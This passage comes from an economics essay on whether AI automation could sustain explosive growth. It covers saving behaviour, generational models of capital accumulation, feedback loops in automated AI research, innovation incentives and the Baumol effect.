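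More recent estimates differ just as much. *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches* (Best, Cloyne and colleagues, 2020) uses jumps in British mortgage rates at certain ratios of loan to house value. Some borrowers put down more money to stay just below a jump, which shows how much consumption they will give up now to pay less interest later. The estimated elasticity is only about 0.1. Marenčák and Nghiem (2024) used a survey of consumers' expectations in the euro area and found 0.7 to 0.8.

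In the example economy these estimates give very different outcomes:

| Estimate | 1/η | Growth per year | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and colleagues, Britain | 0.1 | 4% | 28% |
| Havranek, asset owners, corrected | 0.3–0.4 | 11–15% | 43–50% |
| Havranek and colleagues, uncorrected average | 0.5 | 19% | 58% |
| Marenčák and Nghiem, euro area | 0.7–0.8 | 27–30% | 73–81% |

Only the very top of this range reaches the 30% threshold, but growth would be faster if machines were more productive. The estimate of $15,000 per digital worker implies an A of 1.5. With that A, 30% depreciation and an η of 3, growth is 39% a year and the saving rate is 46%. All of these figures are rough at best, because they apply estimates made when returns were in single digits to returns of 40% or more.

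Whether η rises with income matters more for the exception, and most of the evidence suggests that it falls. Ogaki and Atkeson (1997), in *Rate Of Time Preference, Intertemporal Elasticity Of Substitution, And Level Of Wealth*, studied households in India and found that rich and poor were equally impatient, but that the elasticity 1/η was larger for the rich. Havranek and colleagues found that it was also larger in richer countries. Within countries, studies of rich households or asset owners report elasticities about 0.2 higher than other studies do. This is probably because poor people spend most of their income on necessities such as food, which they can hardly postpone. Best and colleagues, by contrast, found that the elasticity differs little across the population.

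Crossley and Low (2011), in *Is the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Constant?*, tested the usual assumption that η is constant without using data on returns. They proved that a constant η restricts how the shares of spending on different goods can change as a household's budget grows. Actual spending patterns are more complicated than this allows, so η cannot be constant. The test is powerful because data on household budgets are plentiful, but rejecting a constant η does not show that η rises.

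If necessities explain why η is high among the poor, η should fall towards a lower value as people get richer. Suppose that the first 10 units of consumption cover bare needs and that the standard formula, with η = 2, applies to everything above that. The overall η is then 4 at a consumption of 20 and 2.2 at 100. Such an η stays bounded as incomes grow, so it would not stop an explosion. η could still start to rise at incomes far above those of today's rich, and none of these studies could detect that.

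### Saving for status, power or a share of the future

So far people have saved only in order to consume later. Some also want wealth for the status, security or power it brings. If holding a unit of wealth for a year is worth as much to them as m extra units of consumption, the rule becomes

growth rate of consumption = (r + m − ρ) / η

Because m measures the value of wealth relative to that of consumption, it rises when consumption loses value and wealth does not. People who have nearly everything they want to buy may then save a larger share of their income. So even if η rises without limit, saving is guaranteed to be low only if people also lose interest in wealth.

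Competition for control of future AI labour can strengthen the motive to save. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at an unknown date. Productivity growth then jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and each household gets control of a share of the AI workers proportional to its wealth on that date raised to the power λ. With λ = 0 everyone gets an equal share, and with λ = 1 a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more AI labour.

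Maresca uses forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and by Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the likely arrival date. With η = 1 and λ = 1, households start by saving about 80% of output. Without the contest (λ = 0), they reduce their saving, which is negative for the first 5 to 12 years. They expect to be much richer later, so they run down their capital to consume more now. The contest reverses this because an extra unit of capital brings its usual return plus a chance of a larger share of all future income from AI labour.

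The households in the model are identical, so they all save more and still end up with equal shares. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all agreed to save less. He calls the saving rates extreme and expects borrowing limits, differing beliefs and a more gradual arrival of AI to reduce them. Many households have probably never thought about when AI will arrive.

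One objection to the prisoner's dilemma is that the extra saving would also pay for data centres and other AI infrastructure, which could bring AI forward and let everyone enjoy its benefits sooner. The model excludes this by fixing both the probabilities of arrival and the total amount of AI labour. Maresca acknowledges that investment probably affects the timing, and leaves the case where people can accumulate AI labour to later work. Households could compete for larger shares and increase the total at the same time.

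If the objection holds, the contest is more favourable to an explosion, because the saving would help build the machines that start it. But high saving might still not last. In the model, the contest ends when AI arrives, because the shares are then fixed permanently, and households go back to saving only for later consumption. Competition could support reinvestment during an explosion only if people kept competing for something they could still gain through wealth, such as land or political influence.

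## Who receives the income and how much of it they save

When a machine takes over a job, the income that went to a worker goes to the machine's owner. This makes no difference to the single household of the previous section, which is both worker and owner. In a real economy, workers and owners are often different people. If they save different shares of their income, automation changes total saving even when everybody's saving habits stay the same.

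### Separate saving rates for wages and profits

In 1955 the economist Nicholas Kaldor explained total saving by giving wages and profits separate saving rates, an approach that Edhan and Hellman apply to AI. If profits include all income from capital, the formula is

s = s_w × labour share + s_p × (1 − labour share)

where s_w is the share of wages that people save and s_p is the share of profits.

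Suppose wages are 60% of income in two economies. In the first, people save 10% of wages and 40% of profits. In the second, they save 30% of wages and 10% of profits. Both save 22% of output today. If machines do all the work, all income goes to profits. With the productivity and depreciation of the example economy (A = 0.5 and δ = 0.1), the first economy then saves 40% of output and grows by 10% a year. The second saves 10%, which is too little to replace the machines that wear out, so its capital shrinks by 5% a year.

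In 1962 Luigi Pasinetti extended Kaldor's theory to workers who save and so come to own capital and receive profits. Automation takes wage income from these workers but returns some of it to them as profits. As the labour share approaches zero, saving out of wages becomes negligible, and total saving depends only on how much of their profits the owners of capital save, whether or not they are also workers.

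### If owners do the saving

*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) assumes that ordinary workers live "check to check" and save nothing, while capitalists save and invest in robots and in traditional capital such as buildings. Robots act like extra workers, so they make traditional capital more productive and encourage investment in it.

Berg and colleagues try four versions of this model, in which robots compete with all workers in all tasks, only in some tasks, only with unskilled workers, or only in one part of the economy. In the long run, income per person rises by 30% to 240%. Wages fall at first and can take generations to recover. The fall in wages does not reduce investment, because the workers who lose income were not saving any of it.

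Even 240% is small compared with a growth explosion, which would multiply output about fourteenfold in a decade. The direction of the effect matters more here than its size. Automation moves income towards the people who save.

### If only wage earners save

Models that follow people through their lives give the opposite result. In these models, workers save for retirement and retirees live on their savings. Automation then moves income from workers, who are building up capital, to retirees, who are running it down.

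*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) has the simplest version. Everyone lives for two periods, each about a generation long. The young earn a wage, consume part of it and save the rest, which pays for the next period's capital. The old consume all of the return on their savings. Capital lasts for one period. Curvature η is 1, so the share of wages that people save does not depend on the return.

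Firms can produce goods with workers and ordinary machines, or with robots alone. Investors choose whichever pays more, so in equilibrium both earn the same return. When robots improve, investors move their money out of ordinary machines until these are scarce enough to earn as much as robots. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. If a third of the income in ordinary firms goes to capital, doubling robot productivity lowers wages by 29%.

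Suppose that wages are 100, the young save 30 of them, and capital returns twice its cost over a generation. Output is 160, of which the old receive 60. Then robots improve, and capital returns four times its cost:

| | Wages | Income of the old | Output | Saving by the young | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 160 | 30 | 19% |
| First generation after | 71 | 120 | 191 | 21 | 11% |
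| Later generations | 71 | 85 | 156 | 21 | 14% |

When robots improve, output first jumps by 19%, because the old still own the 30 units of capital they saved out of good wages. Their children earn less and so save less, and output ends up 3% lower than before the improvement.

Only one generation gains, the one that was young before the improvement and old after it. Sachs and colleagues show that all later generations are worse off if

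α / (1 − α) > share of wages saved

where α is the share of capital in the income of ordinary firms. The left side measures how much wages suffer when ordinary machines become scarce. The right side measures how much people benefit from higher returns, which is little if they save little. In the example the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.3.

The idea goes back to *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012). In its model, the young are unskilled and invest half their wages in machines and in skills for later life. When machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive, young people's wages fall from 5.10 to 2.03 over two generations, and the number of machines halves. Output nearly triples at first and then falls back, but it ends up 25% higher than at the start because half as many machines can still produce more when each is ten times as productive. Saving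 drops from about 14% of output to 4% and growth stops, so there is no explosion.

### "Robots Are Us"

In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2017) apply the same mechanism to software. Programmers write code, and code and capital together produce goods without further human work. Programmers and other workers also provide services, such as therapy or music. At first, code is useless after one generation, but then a technical advance makes 70% of it last into the next.

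Programmers benefit at first because they can now sell the future rights to their code. But old code accumulates and competes with new code, so programmers' pay falls and many move into services, where they push down wages too. If the young save 20% of their income, national income first rises by 16% and then falls to 13% below its starting level. The economy ends up with over 50% more code and 65% less capital, and people born in the long run are 17% worse off.

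Falling wages explain only part of the loss of capital. Durable code is also a new kind of asset, so savers spend some of the money that would have bought machines on the rights to existing code. Buying those rights counts as saving, but it adds nothing to what the economy can produce.

The outcome is very sensitive to how much the young save. Benzell and colleagues find that if the young save 95% of their income instead of 20%, national income no longer ends up below its starting level. It peaks at 41% above that level and settles at 18% above it, although capital still falls by 35%. It is hard to believe that individuals would choose to save 95%, since a person with η = 1 and no impatience would save only half.

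All these results depend on the assumption that people save from wages and never from profits. Benzell and colleagues note that "households, not robots" save, but some households own robots and reinvest what they earn from them. Berg and colleagues object that a model in which only wage earners save is a poor fit for a country where most of them live from pay cheque to pay cheque. Their own assumption that workers save nothing is just as extreme, since many workers save for retirement.

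### Why the young cannot buy a growing capital stock

In generational models, growth can fail even if wages don't fall. Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli proved in *Finite Lifetimes and Growth* (1992) that if people live for a limited time and leave nothing to their children, long-run growth is zero in any economy with a single kind of output and no increasing returns to scale. This includes the economy in which machines can do every job, where a single household would choose endless growth.

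The old want to consume their wealth before they die, so they sell their machines to the young, who can pay only out of wages. When output is AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers, each worker earns B however many machines there are. The young can therefore never buy more than B units of capital each. A higher A makes the old richer but doesn't raise the wages the young save from. If wages rise with the capital stock but more slowly than it does, growth lasts longer but still fades.

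The proof concerns the long run, but at high returns wealth can grow a great deal within one lifetime. Suppose someone lives entirely off wealth, knows the date of death and plans to leave nothing, with impatience of 2% and an η of 2. If wealth earns 4% a year, this person should let it start shrinking 46 years before death. If it earns 40%, as in the example economy, it should keep growing until about three and a half years before death. For most of that time it grows by 19% a year, the same rate an infinitely lived household would choose.

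Forty years of such growth multiplies a person's capital more than a thousandfold. People who were already old when returns rose would hold growth back, and eventually each generation would have to start again from its wages. But an economy could go through a very large boom before it reached the limit that Jones and Manuelli describe. Two-period models don't show this possibility because they treat everything that happens within a generation as a single step.

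### Other ways to pay for the machines

The young can also buy more machines if machines become cheaper. The working-paper version of *Finite Lifetimes and Growth* adds a separate industry that makes capital goods, and finds that growth can continue if the price of these goods falls fast enough. For example, if the price of computing hardware halves every two and a half years, a constant wage buys about 4,000 times as much computing power after 30 years. The prices of buildings and power plants have not fallen nearly this fast. Increasing returns have a similar effect to falling capital prices, so the research loops described earlier could also allow growth to continue.

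Wages might also rise if people want services that only other people can provide. In a second model by Sachs and colleagues, consumers spend a fixed share of their budgets on such services, so richer robot owners bid up wages and the young can save more. In a simplified version, that share is half, workers produce the services without machines, and the young save 30% of their wages. Each generation's capital is then 23% of what the previous generation's robots produced. The capital stock grows forever if robots produce more than 4.3 times their cost over a generation, and shrinks every generation if they produce less.

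Better robots can therefore turn a permanent decline into permanent growth. A return of 4.3 over 30 years is about 5% a year, far below the returns in the example economy. However, Sachs and colleagues' own version also uses machines to provide services. Berg and colleagues note that that version's baseline values strongly favour decline.

#### Bequests

Parents who care about their children could pass on the gains from automation. Benzell and colleagues accept that this would undo their result, but they cite studies of family finances that find little sign of such generosity. However, parents can leave an inheritance without being generous, because people who do not know when they will die keep some wealth in reserve, and those who die early leave it behind.

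These accidental bequests can restore growth, according to Fuster (1998), in *Effects of uncertain lifetime and annuity insurance on capital accumulation and growth*. In the two-period version of the model, a share p of people die before retirement and their children inherit. Once wages are negligible beside capital, the capital stock multiplies each generation by

p × R × share saved

where R is the return over a generation and the last term is the share of their wages and inheritance that the young save. If a fifth of people die early, η is 1 and nobody is impatient, the young save 44%. Capital then grows in the long run if the return is above about 8% a year. With a return of 40% a year it grows by 29% a year, even though four fifths of all savings end up as consumption in old age. At such returns, each family needs to pass on very little.

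Annuities, which pay an income for life and leave nothing at death, would remove these bequests and the growth they support. Fuster shows that growth can continue even with annuities if there is no maximum age. People who always have some chance of living another year never want to run out of money, so with a high enough return they keep adding to their wealth.

Ownership becomes extremely concentrated in the two-period version of the model. Families with early deaths in several successive generations keep inheriting, and a shrinking fraction of people comes to own nearly everything. Everyone has the same preferences, so this inequality comes entirely from luck.

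#### Taxes and public funds

A government can also move money from the old to the young. In the robot example, it could tax the old by 29 units in each generation and give the money to the young, who would again have 100 units and save 30. Output would stay at 191. After the tax, the old would have 91 units, up from 60 before robots improved, so everyone after the improvement would be better off. The tax does not discourage saving here, because η is 1.

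In Sachs and Kotlikoff's version, the government takes about a fifth of the machines once, when the old receive their windfall, and keeps them as a permanent fund. It reinvests enough to preserve the fund and pays the rest of the return to each new generation of young people. Public saving therefore replaces some private saving. With more usual preferences, taxes on capital would change how much people save. Jones and Manuelli find in a working paper that low tax rates raise long-run growth when the money goes to the young, while sufficiently high rates reduce it.

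#### Companies and patient owners

Companies can reinvest their profits without asking households to save, but shareholders who want to consume can still sell their shares, and someone else must then have the income to buy them. If there are too few buyers, a company's shares become worth less than its machines cost, and its owners would gain if the company paid out its profits instead of buying more machines. Reinvestment can therefore last only if enough owners are content to hold their shares, or if managers can ignore the owners.

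Some owners are probably content to postpone consumption, and their share of capital grows over time. Suppose that a tenth of the capital in the example economy belongs to people who save 58% of their gross income, as in the case with η = 2. Everyone else replaces worn-out machines and consumes the rest of their income. The savers' capital grows by 19% a year, so they own half of all capital after about 12 years and 90% after about 23. The whole economy's growth rises from 1.9% a year to 9.5% and then to 17%, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

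Average saving habits today may therefore be a poor guide to saving during an explosion. A small group of people who reinvest most of their income could eventually set the growth rate, provided they can keep owning what they build. Heirs who spend more would slow the process, and so would large gifts or heavy taxes on the wealthy if the recipients consumed the money. The process is also much slower if owners differ only in impatience. With impatience of 2% for the more patient group and 6% for everyone else, the patient group's share would take 110 years to rise from a tenth to half. But this delay would hardly matter, because the less patient group's capital would also be growing by 17% a year.

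### When automation can pay for itself

Before machines can do all the work, owners may still need workers' savings to finance more automation. Edhan and Hellman ask when this dependence ends. Their model has three inputs: ordinary capital, human labour and "artificial labour", meaning AI systems and robots that do the work of people but that people can build and own like capital. "Breakaway" occurs when saving out of the income from capital and artificial labour covers all the investment that continued automation needs. As a share of output, the condition is

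s₁α + s₂(1 − α)q ≥ i

Here α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, and q is the share of the remaining, labour-type income that goes to artificial labour. The saving rates on income from ordinary capital and from artificial labour are s₁ and s₂, and i is the investment needed, as a share of output.

Suppose that α is 0.35, both saving rates are 30%, and the investment needed is 20% of output. Saving from ordinary capital's income is then 10.5% of output. Saving from artificial labour's income can add as much as 19.5%, depending on q, so breakaway comes when q reaches about 49%. Before artificial labour earns anything, workers have to cover the missing 9.5% of output by saving nearly 15% of their wages.

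This threshold depends heavily on how much owners save. If both saving rates are 50%, breakaway comes when artificial labour earns only 8% of labour-type income. If both are 20%, it comes only when artificial labour earns all of that income, and below 20% it never comes. As machines improve, saving approaches a share 1/η of output, as shown in the previous section. Breakaway would therefore come early if owners had an η of 2, which implies a saving rate of 50%. It would never come at this level of needed investment if their η were above 5, which implies a rate below 20%.

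#### Breakaway with lower output

Automation can help meet this condition even while it lowers output. Giving more tasks to artificial labour raises output only if that labour is plentiful and productive enough compared with the people it replaces. Otherwise output falls, but owners receive a larger share of the income.

For example, suppose half of all tasks are automated, artificial labour earns 45% of labour-type income, and the elasticity between human and artificial labour is 2. If output is 100, owners save 19.3 in total, just short of the 20 they need. Raising the automated share of tasks to 60% reduces output to 97.4 but raises artificial labour's share of labour-type income to 55%, so owners now save 20.7. If the investment needed has risen by less than 0.7, the economy reaches breakaway even though output has fallen.

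This does not mean that the economy as a whole saves more. If workers also save 30% of their income, total saving falls from 30 to 29.2, in line with output. Breakaway measures whether automation can continue without workers' savings, not how fast capital grows. It is also unclear why firms would automate tasks that people do better. Edhan and Hellman assume the required pace of automation and do not derive it from profits.

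Breakaway is a weaker condition than an explosion in another way too. In Edhan and Hellman's main example, it requires enough investment to cover depreciation and automate further tasks, but not to increase the stocks of capital and artificial labour. Breakaway may not be permanent, because automating tasks at a given pace costs more as fewer remain. It costs five times as much when 90% are automated as when half are. Unless the required pace slows, owners' saving has to keep rising to cover this cost.

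Workers' savings need not disappear as automation advances, because artificial labour can raise wages as well as lower them. In this model, near full automation, more artificial labour reduces total wages only if its elasticity of substitution with human labour is above 1/α, or about 2.9 in the example. Workers also gain from AI that makes them better at the tasks they keep.

#### Saving rates that change

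Edhan and Hellman keep saving rates fixed to isolate the effect of moving income from one group to another, so saving rates do not respond to higher returns, greater wealth or expectations about the future. They contrast their approach with a 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero, in which saving depends on wealth. In his model, AI moves income towards capital, and the resulting changes in saving and asset prices can sustain a permanently larger capital stock. They also cite 2026 work by Lagarda and colleagues on how the ownership of AI capital affects household saving and investment.

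Ownership is also central to *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026), which models households that differ in skill and wealth and save partly in case they lose skilled work. In one scenario, automation sharply reduces the pay of low-skilled workers, few households share in its profits, and capital ends up lower than it would be without automation. In another, productivity gains are larger, ownership is broader, and capital ends up higher. Using American data on AI adoption, investment, share ownership and spending habits, Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes.

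That does not make falling saving as likely as rising saving in an explosion. The pessimistic scenario assumes that automation makes old equipment obsolete, which raises depreciation from 6% to about 18%, so part of the fall in capital comes from depreciation rather than saving. Some of the profits from automation also go to owners outside the model, who do not reinvest them in its economy. The world as a whole has no outside owners, so whether these profits pay for more machines depends on whether the people who receive them reinvest them.

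## Whether automated research can take off without much reinvestment

An AI company with money to spend can buy more chips, use the chips it already has for more research, or build factories and robots. Building factories and robots takes a large part of an economy's output, and buying chips takes a smaller part. Research that uses existing chips needs hardly any new saving. Moving chips from serving customers to research counts as saving, because it gives up some output now for output later, but the amounts are small. If such research improved AI quickly enough, the saving rates discussed in the previous sections would matter little at first.

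Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or helps to produce more chips. The research organisation puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. The loops it considers more likely to do so also need more investment.

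### Better software on the same chips

When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, all of whom could look for the next improvement. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

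Let E be the efficiency of the software and N the number of chips. Then

growth rate of E = c × (N × E)^λ / E^β

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β is again the drag from ideas becoming harder to find. If N is fixed, the growth rate is proportional to E^(λ − β), so progress accelerates whenever λ/β is above 1. More chips would speed it up, but acceleration does not depend on buying any.

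For the economy as a whole, λ/β is only about a third. Trammell and Korinek expect it to be higher for AI research. One estimate rises to three fifths after accounting for the fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows. AI companies can avoid that fall by copying their best model. For software, the ratio seems to be above 1, because the computation needed for many AI capabilities has halved about every year, while the number of researchers has taken a little longer to double.

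That last estimate may be too high, because it attributes all progress to researchers when some of it also relied on more computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count both researchers and computing power as research inputs. They assume that these inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1, at the threshold.

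The threshold may matter less than it seems. Suppose that efficiency at first doubles in a year and that λ is 0.5. If λ/β is 1.25, a thousandfold improvement takes about 7.5 years. If it is 0.8, progress slows down and the same improvement takes about 15 years. If automation also makes research five times faster from the start, these times fall to 1.5 and 3 years, so even progress that slows down would transform AI within a few years, without any extra chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combine the initial speed-up with the returns to research and the distance to the physical limits of efficiency, and estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one.

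These calculations treat research effort as a number of interchangeable researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its own model separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency gains are like adding more automated researchers, but extra copies help little if AI cannot do some essential task.

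Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures AI progress by combining results from many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If the ratio of progress to research effort is 1, a self-sustaining acceleration requires this improvement to at least double research effort, a gain of about 15% per point. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from models that had improved by about 16 points, or roughly 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

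### How far research spending could rise

Even if research does need more chips, spending on them starts from a low level. According to Trammell and Korinek, the US spent about $0.5 trillion on information-processing equipment in 2024, less than 2% of its $29 trillion output. That figure covers computers of every kind, and AI research used only part of them.

This spending could rise tenfold, from 1.7% to 17% of output. Total saving would have to rise by much less, because some of the money could come from other kinds of investment. For example, if the share rose to 10% and half of the increase replaced spending on offices, vehicles and other capital, the saving rate would have to rise by only about four percentage points.

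If spending doubled every year, it would use up this room for a tenfold increase in just over three years. After that, investment in computing could hardly grow faster than output unless people saved more. Cunningham and colleagues call this the risk that "we 'run out of GDP'". Further rapid growth in investment would therefore depend largely on whether AI had begun to raise output substantially by then.

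A temporary boom in research could still have lasting effects. With λ/β at a third, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research but not production raises long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. But the boom might also produce machines that can do the remaining work, so that production no longer depends on a slowly growing number of people.

### What makes reinvestment necessary again

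#### Experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments and other work that did not directly train a released model. If experiments are essential, a million new virtual researchers may add little without more chips to run experiments on.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between computing power and research labour. Whitfill and Wu made a first estimate of σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. In an alternative model, which accounts for experiments growing along with the largest AI systems, σ is close to zero, so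 more of one is of little use without more of the other.

The alternative estimate may exaggerate the bottleneck when the number of chips is fixed. Large experiments have required more computing power because AI systems have become larger, and systems could not keep growing without more of it. The computing power needed for a full-size experiment might then level off, although the chips could still run only a limited number of these experiments at a time.

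#### Training

Some software improvements help only large systems. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If a company's training compute is 10, raising efficiency from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. Raising efficiency further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the company has more chips.

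There is evidence that past algorithmic progress has favoured large systems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers expected to have more computing power every year and looked for methods that would use it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale.

#### Data

Research may also require information that comes only from economic activity, such as how a repair went or whether a customer returned. Trammell and Korinek point out that even many "virtual Einsteins" would then have to wait for the economy to grow. Progress would depend on output rather than computing power, and therefore on the saving that makes output grow.

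On the other hand, the amount of data that AI needs to learn a given skill has also halved about every year. Trammell and Korinek suppose that AI needs roughly 10,000 times as much data as the human brain. At the present pace, this gap would close in about 13 years, and automated research might close it sooner. That would reduce the bottleneck, although AI would still need practice to learn a trade, as even quick-witted people do.

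#### Physical production

A software explosion might not cause a growth explosion. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether an idea works, without becoming much better at other jobs. Aghion and colleagues add that physical tasks remain essential to production, so superintelligent software would have a limited direct effect on output. It would have a larger effect by improving physical technology. More productive machines would reduce the saving that a growth explosion requires, but people would still have to build them.

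### Hardware, software and output together

In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) test the prediction that automating AI research would by itself start intense feedback loops. Their model generalises the condition for hyperbolic growth from an earlier section to an economy where better chips and better software both increase the number of virtual researchers.

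A simplified version has only these two fields. Let r be the ratio λ/β in each field, and f the share of its research that AI does. If the number of chips is constant and AI and human researchers combine as capital and labour do in the textbook formula, progress accelerates when

(f × r for software) + (f × r for chips) > 1

If r is 0.8 for software, fully automating software research contributes 0.8, just below the 1 needed for a singularity. Trammell and Korinek estimate an r of about 5 for chips, because chip efficiency has grown around five times as fast as the number of people working on it. Automating just 5% of chip research would therefore add 0.25 and bring the total to 1.05. This may help explain why 5% automation outside software is enough for a singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. But the estimate for chips could be too high, because it leaves out the contribution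 of progress in other industries.

The chip loop needs some saving, since a better design is useless until somebody makes the chips. But the amount saved does not have to grow. A company that always spends the same sum on replacing old chips gets more computing power each time.

Saving matters more once higher output pays for additional chips. Cunningham and colleagues apply Davidson and colleagues' framework to this case, and find that progress accelerates if

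software loop + training loop + research loop > 1

The first term is the effect of better AI on software research. The second is the effect of the extra computing power and data that higher output buys for training. The third is the effect of the extra computing power it buys for research. In the second and third terms, purchases of computing power and data are assumed to rise in proportion to output, as they would with a constant saving rate. As in the condition for hyperbolic growth, the level of that rate affects only the timing of a takeoff.

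If each point on the index brings a gain of 9%, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the other two loops would have to supply 0.44 for the total to reach 1. If two thirds of research spending goes on computing, a rough calculation suggests that each point would have to increase spending on chips by about 4%. Spending on chips would then nearly double over the 16 points that produced the engineers' fourfold gain.

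AI companies could well increase their spending faster than the economy grows for a while. Their revenues have roughly tripled every year, and investors supply most of their budgets in the expectation of later profits. But their spending can keep growing faster than total output only while it is a small part of the economy. Eventually AI would have to increase total output enough to pay for the chips, and there is little evidence so far on how strong that effect is.

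A falling saving rate would weaken the second and third loops but not the first, the software loop. If the saving rate were proportional to output to the power −θ, the strengths of the second and third loops would be multiplied by 1 − θ. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.56 and the other two add up to 0.5. Progress then accelerates if the saving rate is constant, but not if θ is above 0.12. If the software loop alone had a strength above 1, no fall in the saving rate would stop software from accelerating.

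Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their results if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. This is hard to achieve in experiments and physical production, where automating tasks may require new equipment.

### Whether innovation would still pay

Even when there is enough money for research, investors may not want to spend it. An innovator usually earns profits only until someone makes a better product. Economists call this process creative destruction. If an innovation earns a yearly profit until a better one replaces it, its value is

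profit / (r + x)

where r is now the interest rate and x is the average number of times a year that somebody overtakes the leading product.

Suppose an innovation earns a profit of 10 a year while it lasts, and the interest rate is 5%. It is worth about 67 if it lasts ten years on average, but about 9.5 if it lasts one. If developing it costs 20, investors will fund it only if they expect it to last at least about 2.2 years on average. If each innovation lasts that long and raises productivity by 10%, growth cannot exceed about 4.4% a year. Growth of 30% a year would take about 2.75 innovations a year, which investors would fund only if each cost no more than about 3.6.

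Trammell and Korinek note that many growth models avoid an explosion for this reason, even though capital is the only input to research. Automating research does not remove the limit in these models, but it can raise the limit if it makes each innovation cheaper relative to the profits it earns. A larger economy would also increase those profits.

Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which faster AI might end growth. In their model, every innovation has two stages. First a new general technology appears, and then human researchers invent a product that uses it. The inventor has a monopoly until the next product arrives. AI speeds up only the first stage. Aghion and colleagues conclude that as this stage becomes instantaneous, human research falls to zero and growth stops.

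Their published equations do not seem to support this conclusion. In them, the old product keeps earning profits after the new technology appears, until researchers invent a product to replace it. So however fast the first stage becomes, the inventor keeps the monopoly for as long as people need to complete the second stage. In the numerical example, research would continue, with a new product about every 2.2 years. Growth would stop only if the new technology made the old product worthless before anyone had found a use for the technology.

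Aghion and colleagues give two replies of their own. The first is that growth can become explosive again if machines can do the second stage too. The second is that if speeding up the first stage costs money, nobody will pay to do so once human research has become unprofitable, so the process stops before it ends growth. They concede that the second reply fails if AI becomes so advanced that speeding up the first stage costs almost nothing.

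A monopolist that replaces its own products would not risk being overtaken. If an improvement adds 1 to its yearly profit and later improvements build on it, the monopolist earns that 1 permanently. At an interest rate of 5%, the improvement is worth 20 no matter how soon the next one follows, but at the example economy's 40% return it is worth only 2.5. The monopolist also has less to gain from an improvement than an outsider, who could capture the entire profit of 10.

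Competition can also encourage innovation. Aghion and colleagues point to research in which companies at the technological frontier innovate more when competition increases, because they want to escape it, while companies that have fallen behind tend to give up. AI could weaken the frontier companies' incentive to innovate by making imitation almost immediate. Companies might respond by keeping their methods secret instead of patenting them.

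Governments can also pay for research that no investor would find profitable, either because it benefits the public or because they fear that a rival state will get ahead. They would still have to raise the money through taxes or borrowing, so total saving would remain a limit. That limit is fairly loose as long as research needs only a few per cent of output, but it would become much tighter if governments also had to pay for the factories and robots that put the research to use.

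## When spending moves to services that are not automated

A high saving rate pays for machines, but people may not spend much of their growing income on what the machines make. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and later manufacturing, often shrink as a share of GDP, while services with slow productivity growth take up a larger share. Aghion and colleagues argue that this Baumol effect may also limit growth from AI.

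### How the Baumol effect slows growth

Total growth is the average of growth in each part of the economy, weighted by its share of spending. With only two parts,

total growth = a × growth of automated output + (1 − a) × growth of human services

where a is the share of spending that goes to automated output. Suppose this share is one half at first, automated output grows by 30% a year and human services grow by 1%. Total growth then starts at 15.5%, and it would stay there if people always divided their spending equally.

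With an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5, they do not. Let M be automated output and H human services, both starting at 1. Then

Y = 2 / (1/M + 1/H)

a = H / (M + H)

Growth compounds continuously in this example. After five years M is about four times H, only 19% of spending goes to automated output, and total growth is 6.5%. After ten years M is 18 times H, the share is 5%, and growth is 2.5%. By then automated output has grown twentyfold, but total output has only about doubled. However large M becomes, Y cannot exceed 2H, so automation can at most double output relative to human services, and growth falls toward 1% a year.

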